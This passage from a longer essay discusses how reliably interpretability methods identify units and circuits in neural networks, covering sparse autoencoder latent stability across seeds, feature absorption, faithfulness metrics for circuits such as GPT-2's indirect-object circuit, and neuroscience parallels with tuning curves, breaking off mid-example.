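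A network with random weights makes a better baseline, because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomized GPT-2 and found that few latents reappeared consistently, whereas a large share did for the trained model. This difference may not show up in automated interpretability scores, because latents from the random network could still score high, as Heap and colleagues had found.

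The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 (an angle of about 66 degrees) for SAEs trained on Gemma 2, after exploring the data. It is safest to report results at several thresholds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They found that stricter thresholds lowered the share of stable latents for every type of SAE but didn't change how the types ranked.

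The training runs being compared must also be independent. Another team had used a public collection of SAEs to match latents between neighboring layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. Some latents may have matched partly for that reason, since the frozen baselines showed that latents can perform well while staying close to their random start.

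### A new random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with 32,768 latents, on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M. The training text and its order were the same, and only the random seed differed. The researchers counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

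Many of the others made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The unit it was paired with in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

After nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share was falling slowly as runs were added, but the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero. If each run were finding a different sample of the model's real features, more runs should gradually complete the list, and the share should fall toward zero.

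Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent of one run reappeared in the other 95. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the model was different, the SAEs were smaller, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

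Removing the stable latents, those that came back, damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable latents. The larger number compensated for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable ones.

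Stability alone does not show that units are real, since a procedure that always returned the same arbitrary list would also be stable. In the GPT-2 experiments, an SAE with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a top-k SAE with about as many active latents. More training did not eliminate unstable latents in top-k SAEs, and their share settled at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

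Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same region of the activation space. A plane has no natural pair of axes, so one person can describe a position by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and northwest. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

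In this case the plane is a better unit than any direction within it. It is less clear whether this explains the unstable latents in GPT-2. The latents from one run covered much the same region as those from another, but that region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two random regions of that size would also overlap a good deal. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have evidence for the mechanism but no proof that it produces every unstable latent.

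If the plane is the real unit, a method that looks for groups of directions should give more repeatable results. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes one that learns blocks of several directions. Across ten seeds on artificial data, single blocks almost always recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori (doughnut shapes). Other shapes were recovered with some seeds but not others, often because several blocks split them. Larger units therefore helped with some shapes but did not remove the dependence on the seed.

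### A larger SAE

If a larger SAE has latents that a smaller one lacks, they may contain new information or only divide up differently the information the smaller one already captures. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish these cases. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4, 2), and the smaller SAE has one active latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5. It returns (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4. Adding a latent with direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 2 completes the reconstruction, so this latent is novel. Adding instead a latent with the same direction and strength as the first gives (6, 8, 0) and raises the error to 29, because the same vector is added twice. Leask and colleagues call this a reconstruction latent, which can replace its counterpart in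 the smaller SAE but doesn't help when added alongside it.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the larger SAE's latents were sorted by their highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 to the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstruction, while adding those above 0.7 mostly made it worse. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructed text with this phrase unusually badly, which suggests that it had missed something.

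Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. The example of three colors and three shapes shows how this can happen. If each of the six values has its own direction, all perpendicular and of length 1, a blue square produces the activations "blue" + "square". An SAE with six latents reconstructs it with two active latents of strength 1, so with λ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.2. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, can use a single "blue square" latent of strength √2, or about 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 0.14. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the nine combinations if the SAE has enough latents.

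The larger list has disadvantages that neither term of the loss measures. It doesn't show that a blue square and a blue circle share a color. If green triangles never appeared in training, nothing in training would lead the SAE to learn a latent for them, whereas the six basic latents could describe them immediately. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues more generally, on geometric grounds, that a list of points covering the combinations does not recover the separate factors behind them.

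The usual similarity threshold of 0.7 can hide this change. "Blue square" has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with both "blue" and "square", so it would count as the same unit as either one.

To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It had 2,304 entries to describe 49,152 latents, and used about four entries for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

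A meta-SAE would produce a list of parts for any set of directions, so the list alone proves little. But a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Many of the parts also closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, though. The rest may include information specific to Einstein that no combination of general concepts captures.

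### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE can also replace a general latent with more specific ones. This is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, who found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Absorption is less orderly. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the "lion" latent also encodes the first letter and the general one stays off. The general latent then seems to detect words that start with L, but "lion" is an exception that no one would guess from the latent's examples.

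Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents, 82 of 1,347 highly interpretable latents (6%) activated on half of the new passages or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples, so most of the gaps were due to the latents rather than to poorly written passages.

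Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. The 6% may be too low for the SAE as a whole, because the test left out rare latents and those that needed a long context. Together, these made up 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs.

The same unit can also appear several times in one list, as near-copies. Zhang and Wang (2026) checked for this as part of an evaluation of hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They ask whether latents work together as a set of "atomic interpretable units". In such a set, each latent has one meaning, none duplicates another, none is permanently inactive, the set covers all the relevant concepts, and only a few latents are active at once.

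They also measured each latent's share of the total activation, which they call dominance. In a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The most dominant latents were less interpretable and more likely to have near-copies. A figure such as "42% of latents are shared" counts every latent equally, so it can hide problems in the most dominant ones. It would be better to also report the share of activation that comes from shared latents.

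### A new dataset

A neuron's apparent meaning can change when a researcher switches datasets, even though the neuron itself stays the same. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the language model BERT by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and looking for what they had in common. The sentences from any one dataset often suggested a simple concept, but the concept differed between datasets. The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons, so replacing neurons with directions does not solve the problem.

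This is partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences people can write. Suppose a neuron responds to formal lists of names. Its top sentences would be team line-ups in sports reports and lists of plaintiffs in legal documents. A researcher who saw only the sports reports would call it a football neuron.

This check takes little work. The researcher describes the unit from one dataset, then tests the description on others that differ in subject and style. The tests should include weaker activations as well as the strongest, since a few top examples can look coherent even for a random direction. A failure is evidence against the description first, and against the unit only if no reasonable description works across all the datasets.

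### Several true descriptions

Much of this disagreement might be harmless. A map of countries and a map of provinces show different numbers of regions, and both can be correct. Kitcher defended this view for genes, and Leask and colleagues lean toward it for SAEs.

This defense can be tested. Provinces fit inside countries, so anyone with the map of provinces can work out the map of countries. Likewise, if two lists of latents describe the same thing at different resolutions, a simple rule should translate one into the other, and that rule should hold on text that wasn't used to find it.

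| Disagreement | Can a difference in resolution excuse it? |
|---|---|
| One base64 latent becomes three | Yes, if at least one of the three is active wherever the original was, and rarely elsewhere |
| A smaller SAE has no latent for "make sure" | Yes, unless someone claimed that its list was complete |
| Nine color-and-shape combinations replace six values | Yes for familiar combinations, but the nine are not basic units |
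| The latent for words that start with L ignores "lion" | No, because the gap comes from the sparsity penalty and makes the latent's description false |
| A neuron seems to mean different things in different datasets | No, because at least one description was too narrow |
| One squirrel monkey has ocular dominance columns and another does not | No, because researchers examined both at the same scale |
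| Two SAEs that differ only in their seed find different latents | No, because both have the same resolution |

A researcher might explain the last kind of disagreement differently, by saying that the two SAEs learned two sets of axes for the same plane. They would then have to give up the individual latents as units and make claims about the plane. It would be inconsistent to name one latent after a concept and then, when it fails to reappear, say that only the plane was real.

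Another reply is that the units can change as long as the conclusions stay the same. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve equations from physics, such as the one for the flow of heat. Only 1–2% of latents had a match above 0.7 in a run with another seed. But for four of the six equations, the latents' effects were about equally localized, by one measure, across separately trained networks. The paper concludes that the changing latents do not undermine this finding. That is reasonable, but a finding that holds whichever latents the SAE learns is not evidence that any particular set is the right one.

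## Intervening on units and on circuits

An SAE could return the same latents in every run even if the model didn't use them. To learn whether a unit matters, researchers have to intervene on it. If they have the right unit, changing it should change the behavior they attribute to it and little else.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measures both halves of this test for attention heads. The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several heads, each of which moves its own information between positions. The selectivity score for a head h is

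$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

Here Δ is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when the head's output is set to zero. The first term is the damage to the task that the head supposedly serves, and the second is the worst damage to any other task. In a Llama model, removing the top five heads for a task with digits caused damage of 0.545 to that task and at most 0.014 to any other. Removing the top five for dates caused damage of 1.206 to the date task, but also 0.721 to another task. The paper classes both results as clean. But removing the date heads damaged another task more than removing the digit heads damaged their own, so reporting both terms is better than reporting only the difference.

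A unit can also pass this test and still have the wrong name, like the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed.

### Selective neurons

In image classifiers, some neurons respond mainly to one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

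where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favorite class and μ_−max is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron to zero and measured how much worse the network did. If the selective neurons were the network's class detectors, losing them should have hurt most.

In a network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it (a correlation of 0.095). In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. This was mostly due to the early layers. A much larger photograph classifier showed no relationship.

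*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) pointed out a weakness in how Morcos and colleagues measured damage. They had averaged accuracy over all the images, but a claim about a cat neuron mainly concerns images of cats. If removing a neuron makes one of 1,000 equally common classes unrecognizable, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. When the paper measured accuracy class by class, it found that individual neurons did carry information specialized to a few classes.

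Redundancy can also hide a neuron's importance, as it did for the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help choose the word after "an". *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablation can only show whether a trained network uses its selective neurons, not whether it needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by penalizing selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need selective neurons and in some cases worked better without them.

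This is evidence against using selectivity to judge which neurons matter. It is weaker evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis, and Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features.

In a large language model, one neuron may have too small an effect to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 250,880 MLP neurons and measured how removing some of them affected its predictions of written-out reasoning. The median effect of a single neuron was about a quarter of what rounding errors could produce. Rankings of single neurons by importance on two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of about 100 neurons. The right size of group surely depends on the behavior, since six neurons were enough in the case of "an".

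### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers have also tried to locate facts in models. In a method called causal tracing, they give a model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. The model answers "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. They then add noise to the words "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001. Finally, they restore the original activations in a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers raises the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers carry information about the fact.

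*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fact is easier to change by editing the layers where tracing locates it. The test used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and an editing method called ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. At layer 6, the method's usual target, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

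ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. That is one reason to discount these percentages, but Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods. They also designed an editing problem to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with a noisy input and the goal of restoring the true answer. Tracing did help to predict success on this problem, though much less than the choice of layer did.

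The result makes sense if a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, because editing can then overwrite it before or after the point where tracing finds it. Tracing and editing give two experimental definitions of "the place where the fact is stored", and they disagree, as experimental definitions of the classical gene did.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The usual test for a circuit is its faithfulness. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write F(M) for the full model's average score on a task and F(C) for its score when everything outside circuit C is ablated. The circuit is faithful if

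$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Other researchers report faithfulness as a fraction and subtract the score of a model with everything ablated, F(∅):

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3 and the fully ablated model scores 1, faithfulness is (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 67%. Without subtracting the ablated model's score, it would be 75%.

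A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, A and B, and either one is enough for the full score of 4. A researcher who finds only A measures F(A) = 4 and reports perfect faithfulness. To catch this mistake, Wang and colleagues also require completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

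should be small, where the backslash means "without". If K is all of A, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, as large as it could be.

They also require minimality, meaning that each part of the circuit must make a difference once some set of other parts is removed. Without that condition, the whole model would count as a perfect circuit.

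### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They tested it on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the correct name's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) was 3.56 higher, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

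The circuit has 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads then copy "Mary", the name they still attend to, to the output. Several smaller groups support these steps, and one group makes the correct answer less likely.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's lead when everything else was ablated. It also looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, close to the model's full lead of 3.56. The model was therefore using something the circuit lacked.

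This is partly because the model can repair itself. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspected that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust. Other researchers later found the same kind of compensation elsewhere and named it the Hydra effect. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs.

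Self-repair makes an important part look unimportant, but interventions can also make a part look more necessary than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song, while birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. Suddenly silencing the region had upset other regions that could work without it.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically, for an idealized model with redundant parts. It compares ablating weights with patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a different input. A part can be important even if ablating it does nothing, and patching a part can have a strong effect even if the part isn't necessary. More precise measurements would not remove the disagreement, because the two experiments measure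 different quantities.

### One circuit, several scores

The 87% also depended on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways.

| Wang and colleagues' choice | Alternative | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate only the connections outside the circuit | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
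| Replace activations with an average | Replace them with those from another prompt | Lower |
| Spare circuit heads only at the positions where the circuit uses them | Spare them at every position or none, ignoring position | Lower |
| Average over about seven prompts per template | Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the leads, then take a percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

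The last row involves no change to the experiment. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's leads on the same prompts are 3 and 1. The average leads are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. But if we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. It is also not obvious which kind of ablation disturbs a network least. Morcos and colleagues had found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in their photograph classifier, although it is supposed to do less.

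Some of these choices change the task being tested as well as the measurement. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, such as the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Zero ablation removes that shared information too, so the circuit also has to predict that a name comes next.

Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can change which connections belong in a circuit. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true mechanism was known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which were the same for every input. Two ablations gave different results for this connection, each correct for its own test. Zero ablation destroyed the position information, so the connection counted as part of the circuit. Replacing the activations with those from another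 input preserved the information, so the connection was left out. Joshi and colleagues accordingly hold that circuit discovery supports a claim about the effect of one chosen ablation, and that claiming a unique location takes more evidence.

Cruder comparisons can give the same result under different methods, and a ranking that does so is easier to trust than a figure such as 87%. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared neurons important for a given domain with neurons important for other domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Removing a domain's own neurons reduced its accuracy more than removing the others did, under all three methods tested (zero ablation, mean ablation and substitution from another input).

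### Many circuits for one behavior

Even with a fixed test, many circuits may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each could be read as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

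No network had exactly one explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

This count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either. Real models also perform more tasks, and when the same small network had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline stopped at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

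Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts behavior and helps people control it. That view is reasonable, but a researcher who holds it can't also say that the model computes XOR with one particular sequence of gates.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in language models. They gave five Pythia models a sequence of words followed by the start of the same sequence, and the models had to predict the next word. They made versions of this task with rarer and more common words and extracted 75 circuits. The search algorithm dropped any connection whose removal hardly changed the output.

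The circuits differed with word frequency, and rarer words gave larger circuits. But the circuits worked about equally well on each other's words, and in the four larger models, a core shared by most of the frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common words also gave different circuits. Comparing only the diagrams would have suggested that the models had a special mechanism for rare words, which these results don't support.

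In a redundant network, either of two connections may be enough. An algorithm that removes connections one by one can then remove the first one it tests but must keep the second. Small differences in the data can decide which of them survives.

Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including those the algorithm rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit could get much of its score from connections that were not in it.

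### Transfer between prompts and tasks

Makou and colleagues found many circuits for one mechanism, but Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found several mechanisms in one circuit (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits for two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity-binding task, the model reads that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. Rai and colleagues then repeated the search with prompts split equally between the two tasks.

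| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits each failed on the other's task, so the model does the tasks in different ways. (A negative score means the circuit did worse than a model with everything ablated.) But the mixed prompts produced a single circuit that was faithful to both tasks. Its faithfulness scores didn't show whether it was a more general mechanism or a combination of the two separate circuits. It was a combination, since 98% of its connections came from one or both of them.

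People decide what counts as one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter, then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

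When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may merely overlap. The seven pairs for which transfer failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. These results don't conflict with those on rare words, since Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partial transfer. It traced circuits that handle the difference between living and non-living things in several models. The circuits kept working on new data in every model except Qwen, whose circuit got only 33% right. They also worked in a second modified version of the task but failed in a third, where a new search found circuits that did better.

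A circuit can therefore be wrong in two of the ways described at the start. Researchers may treat interchangeable circuits as separate mechanisms, which draws distinctions that make no difference, or treat a patchwork as one mechanism, which lumps together parts that behave differently. To address the second fault, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts by which connections matter for each, then looking for a circuit in each group. They regard the groups as hypotheses that still need testing.

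### Nodes, boundaries and attribution graphs

A circuit also has any faults that its nodes have. The nodes in the indirect-object circuit are attention heads, and its diagram gives each head one job. Makou and colleagues cite later work by Franco and colleagues, who found that the same name-mover head can carry entirely different signals when the prompt is worded differently. If so, "name mover" describes what the head achieves in these sentences but not how it does so.

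Anthropic's attribution graphs use latents as nodes instead. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how to build them. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can each contribute to the outputs of several layers, and substitute it for the model's MLPs. They then trace, one prompt at a time, how strongly each active latent influences the others and the output.

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph also has error nodes for the difference. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects of error nodes the same way it computes those of latents. An error node can have a large effect on the answer, but nobody knows what it represents. A graph can therefore include all the influences on an output and still explain few of them.

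Anthropic has acknowledged these limits. Its 2025 announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, describes the graphs as partially revealing the steps a model takes. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Flaws in the latents can also distort the graph without appearing as errors. The SAE's latent for words that start with L, for example, stays off for "lion". If a transcoder had the same gap, a graph for a question about the first letter of "lion" would show the "lion" latent leading straight to the answer. The graph would omit the more general step, even if the reconstruction were perfect.

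Researchers also have to decide where a circuit ends. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of theirs. Removing most MLPs one at a time did little harm, but removing every MLP after the first layer made the task impossible, so a full account would have to include them. Makou and colleagues found that raising or lowering their search threshold by one step changed a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, with little effect on how well it transferred.

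Faithfulness, or how closely a circuit's score matches the full model's, gives little help in deciding which components belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit they preferred differed by 0.46. They preferred the larger one because tests that removed components at random or in whole groups showed that the smaller one was incomplete. Both did equally badly in the harshest test, which searched for the most damaging subsets to remove.

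### Predictions and sparse models

The best evidence for circuits comes from predictions made before the experiment. The indirect-object circuit detects which name appears twice and picks the other, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the right name would confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%, so the errors came from repeating Mary's name rather than from adding a sentence.

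They conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account had not covered. Still, the description could have failed this test even if the circuit was faithful.

Attribution graphs have had similar successes. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it seemed to compute "Texas" first and then "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", as this two-step account predicts. The result is hard to explain unless those latents carried the identity of the state to a later step. It is weaker evidence that the graph contains every route to the answer.

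Another approach is to train models with cleaner circuits. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the parts needed for simple tasks with computer code.

In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit is small enough for a person to follow every connection, and it is sufficient and necessary for the task.

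Sparse weights remove many of the alternative routes that make ordinary circuits ambiguous. But they also make a model less capable for its size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models show that a transformer can have clear circuits, but not whether ordinary transformers do. Gao and colleagues also reported early results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

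### Which warning signs circuits show

Circuit results are hard to repeat. Searches that should agree return different connections, the faithfulness score depends on which ablation is used, and a circuit found for one version of a task often fails on another. These are reasons to distrust a paper that presents *the* circuit for a behavior from one search and one faithfulness score.

The effects of circuits have not faded as those of candidate genes did. In the tests Makou and colleagues used to set their thresholds, removing the selected connections reduced accuracy on the copying task to zero. The larger models had been right at least 92.9% of the time before the removal.

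Circuit methods have also passed some positive controls. In Miller and colleagues' compiled transformers, three search algorithms recovered the known circuit perfectly once the search used the same kind of ablation as the one used to define that circuit. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. Their method correctly found two mechanisms in those six models, so its failure to find a separate mechanism for rare words is some evidence that there isn't one.

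*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A circuit study should therefore also run its search on a randomized model as a negative control.

Most of the failures concern exact lists of connections, while what the circuits compute is more stable. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. A researcher who does this can make claims about those connections and treat the rest as interchangeable until an experiment distinguishes them.

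## Looking at what the unit leaves out

Controls, repeated runs and interventions all test the parts that researchers have already picked out. A unit can do well on these tests because researchers have kept to the cases that suit it and set the rest aside as noise. They can check for this by looking at the residual, which is what their units leave unexplained about the system.

### Barlow's neurons and the cells nobody studied

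In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow argued for the single neuron as the unit of analysis in five "speculative dogmas", which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. He held that understanding the nervous system means studying interactions between cells, and that the senses represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Perception would depend on a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The faster such a neuron fired, the more certain the thing's presence would be. Researchers who use SAEs hope latents will work in much the same way.

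Neuroscientists usually described a neuron with a tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar (an example from Vyas, 2020). A cell might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 20 times for a slightly tilted one and 5 times for a horizontal one.

This works only for cells with a clear curve, so physiologists tended to look for those. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* describes averaging over preselected neurons as a standard method that misses most of the structure in their activity. Stefano Fusi, a neuroscientist at Columbia, says in an announcement from the university's Zuckerman Institute that for decades researchers discarded all the neurons whose responses they could not understand.

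Bruno Olshausen listed five problems with the accepted view of V1, the primary visual cortex. The first was biased sampling, because electrodes favor neurons that produce large electrical spikes. The second was biased stimuli, because experimenters mostly showed animals bars, spots and gratings. In 2004 he and David Field published a chapter titled "What Is the Other 85 Percent of V1 Doing?"

The Allen Institute for Brain Science later recorded about 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* quotes Saskia de Vries, who led the study, as saying that the earlier work described a very small fraction of the cells but was not a big mistake. Neuroscientists already knew that less specific neurons existed, but were surprised that these were the majority.

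A journal article about 30 well-tuned cells doesn't show how many cells were left out. If one cell in ten is well tuned, the team may have passed over 270 others to find those 30. A reader can learn more from the number of cells the team tried than from the quality of the tuning curves.

### A variable that no single cell reveals

Poorly tuned cells might still be unimportant, but a group of cells can carry information that none of them carries individually. For example, suppose a mouse sees two cues, each black or white. The reward is on the left if the cues match and on the right if they differ. Cell A responds to the first cue and cell B to the second, and both fire more for black.

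| First cue | Second cue | Cell A | Cell B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 10 | 10 | Left |
| Black | White | 10 | 2 | Right |
| White | Black | 2 | 10 | Right |
| White | White | 2 | 2 | Left |

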